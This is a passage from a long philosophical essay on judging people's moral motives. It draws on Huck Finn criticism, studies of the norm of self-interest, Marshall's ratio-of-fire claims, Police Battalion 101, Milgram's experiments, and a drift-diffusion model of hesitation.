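The end of the book makes it less certain that Huck acted for Jim's sake. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the last chapters, which critics call "the evasion". Slave hunters have caught Jim, and he is locked in a cabin from which Huck could easily free him. Huck's friend Tom Sawyer secretly knows that Miss Watson freed Jim in her will, but he wants an escape like the ones in adventure novels, so the boys drag it out for three weeks. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They also hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, and when he bites on it and badly damages his teeth, Huck remarks that nothing could have worked better.

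Clarke thinks a boy who had recognised Jim as a full person, even unconsciously, would not have joined in. Huck never doubts that slavery is acceptable, and he takes no particular interest in any other slave he meets after chapter 16. Even in that chapter, he sympathised with the stranger who owned Jim's children and not at all with the children. When Jim later gives up a chance of freedom to stay with the wounded Tom, Huck explains this by deciding that Jim is "white inside", which lets him admire Jim without changing his opinion of other Black people.

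Clarke offers a rival account of the scene with the slave hunters. He suggests that by then Huck has unconsciously concluded only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than slaves usually get. This explains Huck's behaviour in chapter 16 just as well as Arpaly's account does, and we have no obvious way to tell which unconscious perception he had.

This is underdetermination again, but it affects some conclusions more than others. On both accounts Huck wants to protect Jim from something bad, seemingly for Jim's sake. The accounts differ on whether he sees Jim as an equal. Someone who claims only that Huck cares about Jim, much as Williams's gangster cares about his mother, doesn't need to choose between them.

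The final chapters may also be poor evidence about Huck. Clarke himself favours reading them as an allegory of how white Americans treated black Americans after the Civil War. If Twain was changing the plot to fit an allegory, he may have changed Huck's character too. Holton admits he doesn't know what to make of these chapters, and says they no longer seem to give a careful account of Huck's psychology.

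### What Twain added on tour

Holton objects on different grounds, arguing that Huck is not as blind as Arpaly thinks. She and Schroeder credit Huck with what Holton calls moral blindsight, which is acting for a moral reason with no idea that one is doing so. The name comes from blindsight, the condition in which people respond to things they are apparently not aware of seeing. Holton doesn't claim that moral blindsight is impossible, but he doubts that Huck, or any other case found so far, is a good example of it.

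His evidence comes from Twain's reading tour of 1895 and 1896, when Twain was short of money. The scene with the slave hunters was Twain's most popular reading, and in a note for his introduction he described it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". In the novel, Jim's thanks leave Huck unsure whether he is glad he set out to report Jim. Twain added lines to the reading script in which Huck says he couldn't tell whether he was doing right or wrong. When Huck forces himself to go on, he says that he "just let go and give up".

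If so, Huck doesn't act against his own judgement when he lies to the slave hunters, because by then he has no settled judgement to act against. In a further passage, written in 1896, he complains that his conscience is punishing him for saving Jim and would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up. He tells it that it doesn't know right from wrong. Holton concludes that Huck must already have had some sense that betraying Jim was wrong, since otherwise his conscience couldn't have reproached him for it.

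The published novel is harder to fit to this reading, because Huck says in it that he knew very well he had done wrong. Holton suggests that by "wrong" Huck may mean what his conscience calls wrong, but a reader who hadn't seen the scripts would probably believe he meant he had done wrong. Twain wrote the additions about ten years after the book, and may have changed his mind about Huck or found that audiences liked Huck better this way.

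Arpaly has said that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant. A philosopher can stipulate that a boy has no idea he is doing right, and ask whether he deserves praise. But it is much less clear that real people are like this boy, and that is what matters for understanding them.

Here Holton can appeal to Twain's own life. When Twain was ten, he saw a man throw a lump of iron ore at a slave for doing something awkwardly. The slave died within an hour. Twain wrote that he knew the man had a right to kill his slave, and yet it seemed "somehow wrong", though he couldn't have explained why. He wrote this about fifty years later, when he was firmly against slavery, so his later views may have shaped the memory. As he tells it, though, the boy had a dim moral perception that he couldn't reconcile with his principles.

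Arpaly and Schroeder's real-life example also looks weaker on inspection. They read the Oskar Schindler of Steven Spielberg's film as a self-confessed egoist who regards saving Jews as a lapse from good business sense. Holton goes back to the book behind the film, for which Thomas Keneally interviewed many people who had worked for Schindler. Keneally writes that Schindler was disgusted by an SS raid on Kraków's Jewish quarter in December 1939, before he had bought his factory. He was greedy and fond of pleasure, but on this evidence he knew quite well why he was saving people.

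### Why would anyone make himself look worse?

In the documented cases of moral self-deception, people do something dubious and persuade themselves that it was fine. Moral blindsight would be the reverse, and Holton finds it puzzling. Someone who acts well for a moral reason has every incentive to notice it and take the credit, so it is unclear why he would hide it from himself.

Holton adds that sympathy tends to bring moral beliefs with it, much as seeing something tends to make us believe it is there. We can override the belief, as we do when we have measured the two lines in an optical illusion and found them equal, but the lines still look unequal. If Huck feels for Jim, betraying him will still look wrong, whatever the people of his town have taught him.

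These are good reasons to expect that complete unawareness is rare. But the argument from self-flattery holds only if moral motives make people look better, and that depends on the values of whoever is judging them. Huck expects his neighbours to despise him as a "low-down" abolitionist if they find out he kept quiet about Jim. To think well of himself for saving Jim, he would have to think that everyone he knows is wrong about slavery, and it is much easier to conclude that he is a weak boy who was badly brought up. Goebbels considered compassion a failing in a good Nazi. The student who preaches from *Atlas Shrugged* admires selfishness, so he would be embarrassed to discover that he is kind.

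Someone can also be more moral than he says he is without deceiving himself. Some German policemen who would not take part in mass shootings told their comrades they were too weak for it, which was safer and perhaps less insulting than saying the shootings were wrong.

Modesty or scrupulousness can have a similar effect. In *Critical Self-Reflection and Self-Perceived Altruism* (1987), Daniel Batson and colleagues reported that thinking about why they had helped someone could lead people to rate themselves as less altruistic, particularly if they valued honest self-knowledge. A person determined not to flatter himself can usually find some selfish reason for a good deed, and he may then assume it was the real one.

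### The norm of self-interest

Alexis de Tocqueville thought that Americans in general had this habit. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he reported that they liked to explain nearly everything they did by self-interest properly understood. They would cheerfully show how regard for themselves led them to help one another and to give up time and money for the public good. He thought that they often did themselves an injustice and were, in Henry Reeve's translation, "more anxious to do honor to their philosophy than to themselves". They gave way to spontaneous, unselfish impulses like everybody else, but wouldn't admit it.

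In *The Norm of Self-Interest* (1999), the psychologist Dale Miller argues that in the United States self-interest is a social norm as well as a motive. People believe that others act from self-interest and that doing so is sensible and normal. Someone who works hard for a cause that doesn't benefit him therefore seems to owe people an explanation, and self-interest is the one they accept most readily. Miller cites the sociologist Robert Wuthnow's interviews with American volunteers. Many were reluctant to say they volunteered out of compassion, and said instead that it gave them something to do or got them out of the house.

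People seem to overestimate how selfish others are. In *The Disparity Between the Actual and Assumed Power of Self-Interest* (1998), Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for $15, and to guess how many of their fellow students would agree.

| | Would give blood for nothing | Would give blood for $15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students who agreed | 63% | 73% |
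| Students' guess | 33% | 62% |

Offering money raised students' stated willingness to give blood by 10 percentage points, while the students expected it to make a difference of 29. Agreeing to give blood is easier than giving it. Still, a student who believes two-thirds of his fellow students would refuse to help without pay may well feel he needs an excuse for helping.

In some of the studies in Ratner and Miller's *The Norm of Self-Interest and Its Effects on Social Action* (2001), students read about a threat to funding for research on a disease that affected only one sex. Students of the other sex could object to the cut just as strongly, but they were less comfortable acting against it and expected people to be puzzled or annoyed if they did. The researchers also varied the name of a campaign group. Students with no personal stake were more willing to act when the name made clear that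 the group was for both men and women. The name couldn't have given them a personal stake in the disease, so it seems to have made them feel permitted to act on a concern they already had.

People without a stake may simply care less, though that doesn't explain the effect of the name very well. Part of the reason may be that they think those affected should take the lead, in which case the students were being tactful rather than trying to look selfish. Daniel Effron and Miller later found, in *How the Moralization of Issues Grants Social Legitimacy to Act on One's Attitudes* (2012), that people felt more comfortable speaking up about an issue the more they connected it with their moral values. The effect was strongest when they had no material interest in the issue. Moral values can therefore also be an acceptable reason to speak up, and the norm is less strict than Miller's first paper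 might suggest.

### Buying a candle for charity

If people want to help but would rather not look like helpers, they should give more when they have a self-interested reason to cite. Holmes, Miller and Lerner tested this in *Committing Altruism under the Cloak of Self-Interest* (2002). They asked people to donate to a charitable cause and offered some of them a candle in return. People gave more when they could treat the donation as a purchase if the cause was one of serious need, but the candle made little difference for a less pressing cause.

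That last detail matters because people who paid only because they wanted a candle should have wanted it about as much whoever got the money. Holmes and colleagues call the purchase an "exchange fiction". It lets people act on their compassion without presenting themselves, to others or to themselves, as someone who gives whenever asked. This suggests a further reason to disguise a kind motive. A man who admits that he gave because children were suffering will find it harder to refuse the next collector than a man who can say he just wanted a candle.

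Offering people something in return doesn't always increase donations. In *The Counterintuitive Effects of Thank-You Gifts on Charitable Giving* (2012), George Newman and Jeremy Shen reported six studies in which people expected gifts such as pens and mugs to increase donations, but the gifts reduced them. These studies didn't directly replicate the candle experiments, since a donation with a thank-you gift is still presented as a donation, and the gift may only make the donor feel that someone is trying to bribe him. But they do mean the candle result can't be a general rule about rewards, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on the original experiments alone.

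People may have good social reasons to hide a moral motive. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Julia Minson and Benoît Monin asked meat eaters for words they associated with vegetarians, and 47% of the meat eaters gave something negative. Those who more strongly expected vegetarians to look down on them gave more negative words. Someone who gives up meat out of concern for animals may have a more pleasant dinner with meat eaters if he says he did it for his cholesterol.

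### When the selfish account is true

But he may really be worried about his cholesterol. This research doesn't justify assuming that a person who gives a selfish reason must be hiding a better one. Wuthnow's volunteers may have wanted to get out of the house. Even in the candle experiment, people may have given to the needier cause because they would have felt guilty walking past it, and the candle helped them relieve that guilt without embarrassment.

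A well-known story about Abraham Lincoln raises the same question. He was arguing on a coach journey that selfishness is behind everything people do, when he saw some piglets drowning in a slough and their mother in distress. He stopped the coach, ran back and pulled them out. His companion asked where the selfishness was in that. Lincoln answered that it was "the very essence of selfishness", because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying over her pigs.

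The philosopher Joel Feinberg replied that Lincoln would hardly have lost his peace of mind unless he already cared about the pigs. This reply is strong but not conclusive, because some people hate an animal's squealing as others hate a car alarm, and only want it to stop. But Lincoln could have escaped the noise by staying on the coach, and he expected the thought of the pigs to bother him. So he probably cared about them and misdescribed his motive because of his theory of human nature.

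The strength of a selfish explanation as evidence depends largely on who hears it. Suppose the man with the gun has friends who admire toughness and laugh at pity. He would very likely tell them that he lost his nerve, whether that was true or he spared the stranger out of pity. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so his friends learn almost nothing from his answer. The same answer would be stronger evidence if he gave it to someone who would have thought better of him for feeling pity, such as his sister, because he would be passing up a chance to look good.

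Observers can also check whether a person's conduct follows the interest he claims to have. Suppose a volunteer says she is only there for her CV. If she leaves as soon as she has a job, she was probably telling the truth. If she is still there five years later and has never put the work on her CV, her friends may reasonably stop believing her.

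## What do people who hesitated to do harm tell us?

The man with the gun is imaginary, so nobody can check what stopped him. But real soldiers, policemen and volunteers in experiments have been told to kill or hurt strangers, and historians and psychologists have tried to find out how many held back. Finding out why is harder, because people can have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with the victim.

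### Soldiers who didn't fire

During the Second World War, the journalist S. L. A. Marshall worked as a historian for the US Army and interviewed groups of soldiers soon after combat. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he wrote that on average no more than 15% of the infantrymen in an engagement had fired at the enemy, although the others hadn't run away. Even in the most spirited companies, only about a quarter had fired.

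If this were true, it would be remarkable, because a soldier who won't shoot at people who are trying to kill him is risking his life, whereas the man with the gun gave up money. According to American Heritage (1989), Marshall had several explanations, some of which contradict each other. He thought fear paralysed some men and others left the work to their comrades. He also thought civilisation had taught the ordinary man such a dread of aggression that it "stays his trigger finger" without his noticing.

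Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist, turned this last idea into a general theory. In *On Killing*, he argues that most people have an intense innate resistance to killing human beings, and that in most circumstances soldiers will die before they overcome it. He thinks armies learned to train this resistance away only after 1945, and cites Marshall's reports that 55% of American infantrymen fired in Korea and over 90% in Vietnam. As Engen (2023) points out, most of Grossman's historical evidence comes from Marshall.

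Nobody has found the data behind Marshall's original figure. The historian Roger Spiller looked for them in the 1980s. Marshall had said at different times that he interviewed about 400, more than 500, and 603 rifle companies. He also said he needed at least two days for each, so Spiller calculated that even 400 would have kept Marshall busy until the autumn of 1946. Marshall's surviving notebooks contain no sign that he counted who had fired, and the assistant who usually sat in on the interviews couldn't remember him asking about it. Spiller concluded that the systematic data were an invention.

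*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) draws on an interview with an officer who had escorted Marshall in Korea. The officer remembered Marshall taking a few cryptic notes and raising the subject of firing only in passing. Chambers thinks Marshall's famous figure for the share of soldiers who fired their weapons was probably a guess.

Engen, a Canadian military historian, looked for independent evidence in over 150 questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled out in 1944 and 1945, shortly after combat. None of the officers mentioned riflemen failing to fire. Those who complained about shooting said their men shot too much, which wasted ammunition and gave away their positions. The questionnaires weren't designed to count who fired, and they cover only one army. Still, an officer would surely have noticed if three-quarters of his riflemen weren't firing.

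The evidence supports only a weaker version of Marshall's claim, that some soldiers didn't fire in some battles. There are a few wartime complaints about this, mostly from the US Army, but no good reason to think it was true of most soldiers.

Even an accurate count wouldn't have shown a resistance to killing. In *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, Engen (2011) notes that Marshall could hardly have interviewed the same company about several battles, so he couldn't know whether the same men held back each time. A soldier might also fail to fire because he was terrified or exhausted, couldn't see anyone to shoot at, or was in a place where both sides had informally agreed to leave each other alone. Or he might be letting the enemy come closer, as he was trained to do. A Canadian training article from May 1944 told soldiers to wait, and wait again, however frantic they felt. Counting shots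 wouldn't distinguish a soldier following that advice from one who couldn't bring himself to kill.

Marshall also reported that machine-gun crews fired much more reliably than riflemen. A simple resistance to killing doesn't easily explain this, since a machine gun is likely to kill more people than a rifle. But a machine-gunner has comrades beside him who would notice if he stopped, and who share the responsibility if he keeps firing.

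Engen thinks that any resistance people have to killing is ethical and comes from upbringing and culture, so it isn't innate. Its origin hardly matters for judging motives, because a man who has learned to care about strangers does care about them. It matters more whether he is reluctant for the enemy's sake or only averse to the act of shooting. We couldn't have learned which from Marshall's figure, even if it had been right.

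### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 faced unarmed victims, and their commander gave them a chance to refuse. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, and served in occupied Poland. On 13 July 1942 it had orders to round up the Jews of the village of Józefów, send the young men to a work camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people.

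*One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs the day from postwar interrogations of 210 former members. The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, explained the orders with tears in his eyes, then said that any of the older men who didn't feel up to the task could step out. One man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve more men came forward.

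Others dropped out later. Some asked their sergeant for a different job, and some lingered around the trucks, trying to look busy. One man shot an old woman and then couldn't continue. Another found that his second victim was a German Jew, a mother from Kassel who was there with her daughter, and asked to stop. A third kept shooting until the fourth round, when he missed, deliberately or accidentally, and ran into the forest to vomit. Most of the men kept shooting until the end.

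Browning (2024) estimates in *Ordinary Men*, first published in 1992, that perhaps 10% of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Fear of punishment doesn't explain why the others did. Trapp protected those who refused, and in decades of postwar trials no defendant could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning gives more weight to conformity. The battalion had to carry out the shooting, so a man who stepped out left it to his comrades and risked their contempt.

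Most refusers told their comrades that they were "too weak" to kill, because saying they were "too good" would have been a reproach to everyone who stayed. We can infer very little about a man's motive from this excuse, since those who thought the killing was wrong had the same reason to give it as those who couldn't stand the blood.

Some refusers gave other reasons after the war. One said he was a craftsman with his own business at home, so he didn't need a career in the police. A reserve lieutenant, whom Browning calls Buchmann, said much the same, and added that he had known many Jews through his work. Having a business at home explains why these men had little to lose by refusing, but not why they wanted to refuse. Buchmann's remark about knowing Jews comes closer to a motive.

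The men's later behaviour is more revealing. The battalion went on to force thousands of Jews onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, usually with auxiliaries who did the most brutal work. Decades later, its members still could not hide their horror at the shooting in Józefów, but they described the deportations with detachment. A standard remark was "I was only in the police cordon there."

The people on the trains died, as did the people shot in the forest. If the men had been horrified mainly on their victims' behalf, the trains should have troubled them too. Many of them seem to have hated doing the shooting and seeing the results, and might well have pressed the silent button that kills a stranger far away. But this isn't certain, because some may have pitied only the victims they saw die, and many had become numb by the time of the trains.

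Buchmann, by contrast, told Trapp that he would take no part in actions against Jews unless explicitly ordered to, and asked for a transfer back to Hamburg. A horror of blood would not explain why he stayed away from the round-ups as well as the shootings. Even he gave way at least once, leading his men to a shooting when Trapp was absent and the local Security Police gave the orders.

Other men claimed that they had spared people when nobody was watching. They said they hadn't shot infants during the round-ups, or had held their fire on patrol if no zealous comrade was there to report them. If they were telling the truth, they probably cared a little about the victims, because they disobeyed orders without hope of praise. But they were former policemen under investigation for murder, so they had an obvious reason to say this whether or not it was true.

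### Goldhagen's willing executioners

Daniel Goldhagen used many of the same interrogations and reached a very different conclusion. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) records his argument that ordinary Germans killed Jews because they shared a virulent antisemitism and believed the killing was just. On this view, most of them had no moral objection to the killing, and those who seemed reluctant were only squeamish.

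Goldhagen points out that the killers did much that nobody had required. One member of the battalion testified that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. Members ordered copies of photographs of the killings as souvenirs. In the last weeks of the war, one of Himmler's adjutants told the guards on a march from the Helmbrechts camp to stop killing Jews and to treat their prisoners well. The guards went on to kill 275 of the 580 Jewish women on the march, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them. Obedience can't explain these killings, since the guards had been ordered to stop.

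Browning agrees that many ordinary Germans killed voluntarily but denies that they all thought alike. One of his witnesses, Oswald Rufeisen, was a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter in a German police station in Mir. Rufeisen had no reason to make the policemen look better than they were, and he described the second in command as a beast in human form. But he also said that three of the thirteen Germans always stayed away from the killing of Jews, and that nobody bothered them about it.

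Browning also doubts that the killers needed a special hatred of their victims. In January 1943 some German policemen were on their way to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a colleague. They went to the village of Niezdów, where only old people had stayed behind, shot twelve to fifteen of them, burned the village down and went back to the cinema.

The two historians even describe the same man differently. Goldhagen opens *Hitler's Willing Executioners* with Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann, who led one of the battalion's companies in killing Jews. Hoffmann refused in writing to sign a pledge that his men would not steal, because he felt it insulted his honour. Goldhagen sees a zealous killer who could refuse an order he found morally objectionable, and who evidently didn't object to the killing. Browning describes an ambitious officer with crippling stomach cramps, and thinks the killings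 at least partly caused them. Hoffmann hid the cramps to keep his command. Like Himmler's stomach pains, they are poor evidence of a troubled conscience.

Browning seems to be right that the men varied. Goldhagen shows that many men killed eagerly, but not that those who killed without enthusiasm secretly agreed with them. The disagreement also affects what we can infer about any one policeman, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 85% of the men killed and, for simplicity, that everyone who refused did so out of concern for the victims.

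| Share of the battalion with no concern for the victims | Share of those with concern who killed anyway | Share of the killers with no concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 70% | 59% |
| 80% | 25% | 94% |

The percentages in the first column are invented, and the others follow from them. If half the men had no concern for Jews to begin with, learning that a particular man killed raises the probability that he had none only from 50% to 59%. If far more of them had none, as Goldhagen would expect, the same act is much stronger evidence that he had none either. As in the friends' calculation about the man with the gun, the answer depends on how often people who care act as if they didn't, which is what the two historians disagree about.

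### Milgram's volunteers

The psychologist Stanley Milgram could vary the situation in his experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. A volunteer believed he was helping with a study of learning. A scientist told him to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, and to increase the voltage each time. The other man was an actor who received no shocks but complained, cried out in pain, demanded to be released and finally fell silent. Browning compares the experiments with Józefów and describes how the results changed with the set-up.

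| Set-up | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The volunteer hears the victim but can't see him | About two-thirds continue to the highest shock |
| He both hears and sees the victim | 40% continue to the highest shock |
| He has to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% continue to the highest shock |
| He does a secondary task while someone else gives the shocks | Nearly everyone continues |
| Fellow participants, who are actors, refuse to go on | 90% of volunteers also stop |
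| He can choose the level of shock himself | Nearly everyone chooses very low shocks |
| The scientist is not watching directly | Many secretly give lower shocks than instructed |

We learn most about motives from the last two results. Left to themselves, very few volunteers wanted to hurt the man. When the scientist wasn't looking, many went easier on the man even though they didn't dare to refuse openly. They had nothing to gain by cheating and risked annoying the scientist.

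Many of those who continued were also visibly distressed. In his first report, in 1963, Milgram described people who sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. He took this as a sign that hurting someone went against their values. Some may have been worried about the victim, but others may have been afraid of confronting the scientist, or of getting into trouble if the victim died. Their distress shows that they weren't indifferent to what was happening, but it doesn't show whether they were worried about the victim or themselves.

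The volunteers' beliefs about the shocks also matter. About a year later, Milgram sent them a questionnaire, and 56% said they had fully believed that the other man was getting painful shocks. Another 24% had some doubts but thought he probably was. Milgram's assistant analysed these answers, but Milgram left the analysis unpublished. In 2020 Gina Perry and colleagues published a study of it. Volunteers who fully believed in the shocks tended to stop earlier.

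If so, some of the people who went to the end were less willing to hurt anyone than they appeared, because they suspected that nobody was being hurt. But people who have given a stranger what looked like dangerous shocks have a good reason to say afterwards that they saw through the trick, and the questionnaire can't show whether they had doubts at the time.

In 2015, Alex Haslam, Stephen Reicher and colleagues used the Yale archive to argue that the volunteers obeyed because they identified with the experiment's scientific aims. Many volunteers had written to Milgram that they were glad to have contributed to important research. But Milgram had already sent them a report explaining why the research mattered, so they may have taken the idea from him.

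Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened instead to 91 recordings of interviews made within minutes of the experiment. In 2017 they reported that obedient volunteers did not tend to cite a commitment to science as their reason. The volunteers said, for example, that they had been following instructions, or that they hadn't thought the man was really being harmed. These are also excuses, but they make it less likely that most volunteers saw themselves as serving science while giving the shocks.

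### When other motives win

Someone who knowingly does serious harm without anyone forcing him to may have no moral motivation, but there are at least three other possibilities.

The simplest explanation for why someone hesitates but still does harm is that he had a moral motive and something else outweighed it. Milgram's results are good evidence that this happens. Some people gave severe shocks when instructed to, but many similar people gave mild ones when they could choose the level. The pressure to obey and the wish to spare the victim both seem to have been real, and small changes in the set-up affected which one prevailed.

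Trapp's case is much worse. Witnesses saw him weeping "like a child" during the massacre at Józefów, complaining about his orders but insisting they had to be carried out. The tears suggest he was not indifferent, although he may have been weeping partly for himself and his men. If he felt something for the victims, it was too weak to stop him organising a mass murder, and it does not excuse him.

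### Excuses that switch conscience off

A person may also have moral standards that he fails to apply to what he is doing. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. On his account, people usually avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can keep from condemning themselves by thinking about the act differently. They give it a harmless name, compare it with something worse, play down the injury, or say that someone else is responsible. They may also tell themselves that the victim deserves it or is less than human.

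Trapp offered his men several of these excuses before the shooting began. He said the orders came from above, and that it might help to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Another excuse is "I was only in the police cordon." Milgram's related idea was that obedient people come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and so feel responsible only for doing the job well.

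A man who never cared about his victims can offer the same excuses in court, so an excuse is better evidence if it comes before the harm and changes what people do. In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson had students punish groups of people with what they believed were electric shocks whenever the groups made poor decisions. Some students overheard an assistant describe the group as an "animalistic, rotten bunch", while others heard that its members were perceptive and understanding. The students gave stronger shocks to people they had heard described as animals, and also when they shared responsibility for the shock level with others.

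If people become harsher when they have an excuse, something must have been restraining them before. That may have been conscience, but it may also have been fear of what the experimenters would think, since sharing responsibility protects people from others' blame as well as their own.

With practice, disengagement may also become easier to keep up. In 2005 Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo reported a study of staff at prisons that carried out executions. Those who took part directly in the executions endorsed more of these justifications than the staff who comforted the prisoners and the families. They may have adopted the justifications to cope with the work, or been willing to do it because they already believed them.

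### Harm that seems right

The third possibility is that the person thinks he is doing right. Alan Fiske and Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated in this sense. Drawing on history and anthropology, they describe parents who beat children to teach them respect, men who kill to avenge an insult, and families who murder a daughter to protect the family's honour. In their view, such people often feel they must hurt someone to keep a relationship as it should be, or to restore it.

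Engen mentions that in 1995, the motive in 53% of known homicide cases in the United States was an altercation over something relatively trivial, such as an insult or jostling. Selfish motives don't easily explain why someone would risk life in prison over a push in a bar. Fiske and Rai would say that the killer thought he was punishing a wrong. But he may also have been drunk and furious, and thought about right and wrong only afterwards, so their claim that most violence is morally motivated seems hard to establish.

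The theory better fits some of the killers Goldhagen describes. One policeman said that at the time he was convinced the Jews "were not innocent but guilty", and that it never occurred to him that the orders might be unjust. If he was telling the truth, a moral judgement helped motivate him. The judgement was monstrous and false, and like Arpaly's extremist Ron, he deserves no credit for acting on it.

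Bandura would count the same statement as an excuse, because persuading oneself that a cruel act serves a good cause is one of his forms of moral disengagement. On his account, the man is already under pressure to kill and the belief removes an obstacle, whereas Fiske and Rai hold that the belief is what makes him want to kill.

Behaviour can sometimes show whether a man had his own motive for killing or only needed a justification to get through an unpleasant order. If he only needed the justification, he should stop killing when the order is withdrawn. The guards from Helmbrechts didn't stop, so they had some motive of their own. Goldhagen would say the guards thought Jews deserved to die, but they may simply have hated Jews, or enjoyed having power over them.

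Some experimental evidence also suggests that these are different processes. Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham reported in 2017 that dehumanising victims made people more willing to harm them for personal gain, but not for moral reasons. This makes sense if someone who wants to punish a wrongdoer needs to think of him as a person who can be guilty and can understand why he is suffering. However, the participants only answered questions about violence, and Nazi propaganda described Jews as both guilty and subhuman.

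### What a real lack would look like

To show that someone lacks moral motivation, an observer would need to find harm that none of these explanations covers. The person would have to know what he was doing and be able to refuse without suffering much for it. He would do it for money or amusement, without believing that the victim deserved it. He would be just as harsh when his superiors left the room, and whether the victim was a name on a list or a child in front of him. He might have excuses ready for the police, but he would be no more reluctant without them.

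A single act can't show that someone cares about nobody. Even a long series of murders may show only that the killer doesn't care about a certain kind of victim. The Helmbrechts guards killed Jewish women and left other prisoners alive, and Captain Hoffmann, who organised the killing of Jews, was indignant at the suggestion that his men might take things from Poles without paying. People who don't care about one group may be loyal friends and scrupulous about money. An observer also has to look at how someone treats family and friends, because he may care about them, as Williams's gangster cares about his mother.

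A lack of feeling for victims may also be recent. Lieutenant Gnade, another of the battalion's officers, once hurried his men back from Minsk so that they wouldn't have to take part in killing. He later became the battalion's most sadistic killer. Someone who met him only then would have had good reason to think he felt nothing for his victims, but would have been wrong to assume he had always been that way.

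## Does a slow decision show mixed motives?

The man with the gun aims, then takes a while to put it away and go home. His friends may take the delay as a sign that he was torn. They may also think that a better man would have refused immediately and a worse one would have fired immediately.

Psychologists have tested whether people take hesitation as a sign of mixed motives. Most of the evidence on whether that inference is correct comes from mathematical models and from experiments in which people share money.

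### What people infer from a pause

In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decides quickly what to do, while Nate decides only after long and careful thought. Some participants read that both men handed in the wallets, and the rest read that both kept the money.

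Readers thought Justin had a worse moral character than Nate when both men kept the money, and a better one when both handed it in. They also thought Justin had been much more certain, rating his certainty 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 2.3 for Nate. Once the researchers allowed for this difference in certainty, the difference in moral ratings disappeared.

These readers saw the two men side by side, which may have made speed seem more important. In a second experiment, each of 553 students read only one version of a story. Pamela, who is struggling to support her two children, works for a wealthy bachelor with a suspicious interest in her son. He offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. Depending on the version, she takes three seconds or three days to decide, and either accepts or refuses.

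The students thought worse of Pamela if she sold her son in three seconds than if she took three days. They thought only marginally better of her if she refused in three seconds rather than three days (p = 0.09), so the evidence that speed counts in a person's favour is weaker than the evidence that it counts against them. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly she wanted to protect her children and to get the money. The table shows the average rating for protecting the children minus the average for the money.

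| Pamela's decision | After three seconds | After three days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Accepts | −3.3 | −1.7 |

The students thought Pamela had more mixed motives when she decided slowly, whatever she decided. Critcher and colleagues think people infer certainty from speed, motives from certainty, and character from motives. Their results fit this, but they varied only her speed and her decision, so some students may have formed an opinion of Pamela first and then attributed matching motives to her.

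A 2000 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues had reached a different result with a story about a hospital director who must choose between paying for a child's transplant and buying equipment. Participants judged him more harshly the longer he thought about it, even if he finally let the child die. Critcher and colleagues gave 181 students the version in which the child dies and found the reverse. On a nine-point scale of how much punishment he deserved, the director scored 4.2 if he decided quickly and 3.4 if he decided slowly. They concluded that the earlier result was probably a fluke. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of Critcher's experiments.

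Later research on observed decision times had similar results, though. In the four studies of *The effects of observed decision time on expectations of extremity and cooperation* (2017), people expected a fast decision about contributing to a common pool to be either very selfish or very generous. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences* compares an instant "Yes!" to an invitation on a date with a "yes" that comes after a pause. In its experiments, participants inferred that people who deliberated for less time liked their choice more.

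Even if people do reason like this, they may be unfair to people who decide slowly. Nate may have hesitated over the wallet because he was behind on his rent and Justin was not. In that case, Nate might care about honesty as much as Justin does and just face a stronger temptation.

### A model of hesitation

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, is usually used to connect hesitation with preferences. In this model, a person choosing between two options keeps a running balance of the considerations on each side. The balance starts at zero and tends to drift towards the option he favours overall, but random noise also pushes it up and down, perhaps because different thoughts occur to him at different moments. He decides when the balance reaches a bound, +a for one option or −a for the other.

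Suppose that the man with the gun goes home if his total reaches +a and fires if it reaches −a. The drift, v, is how strongly his motives taken together favour going home, and s is the amount of noise. The bound, a, is how much he needs to be swayed before he acts, so a cautious man has a higher one. From the formulas in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes* (2016), we get:

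average decision time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

chance of the favoured choice = 1/(1 + exp(−2av/s²))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. The table applies the model to three imaginary men, with s = 1 and time in arbitrary units.

| | Drift (v) | Bound (a) | Average time | Chance of the favoured choice | Chance of taking longer than 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
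| Decided man | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Torn man | 0.2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Cautious man | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | Over 0.999 | 0.41 |

If the friends knew that he was either decided or torn, a pause longer than 1 would be good evidence that he was torn, because the torn man is about five times as likely to take that long. A quick decision would be weaker evidence that he was decided, because about three in ten of the torn man's decisions take less than 0.48, the decided man's average.

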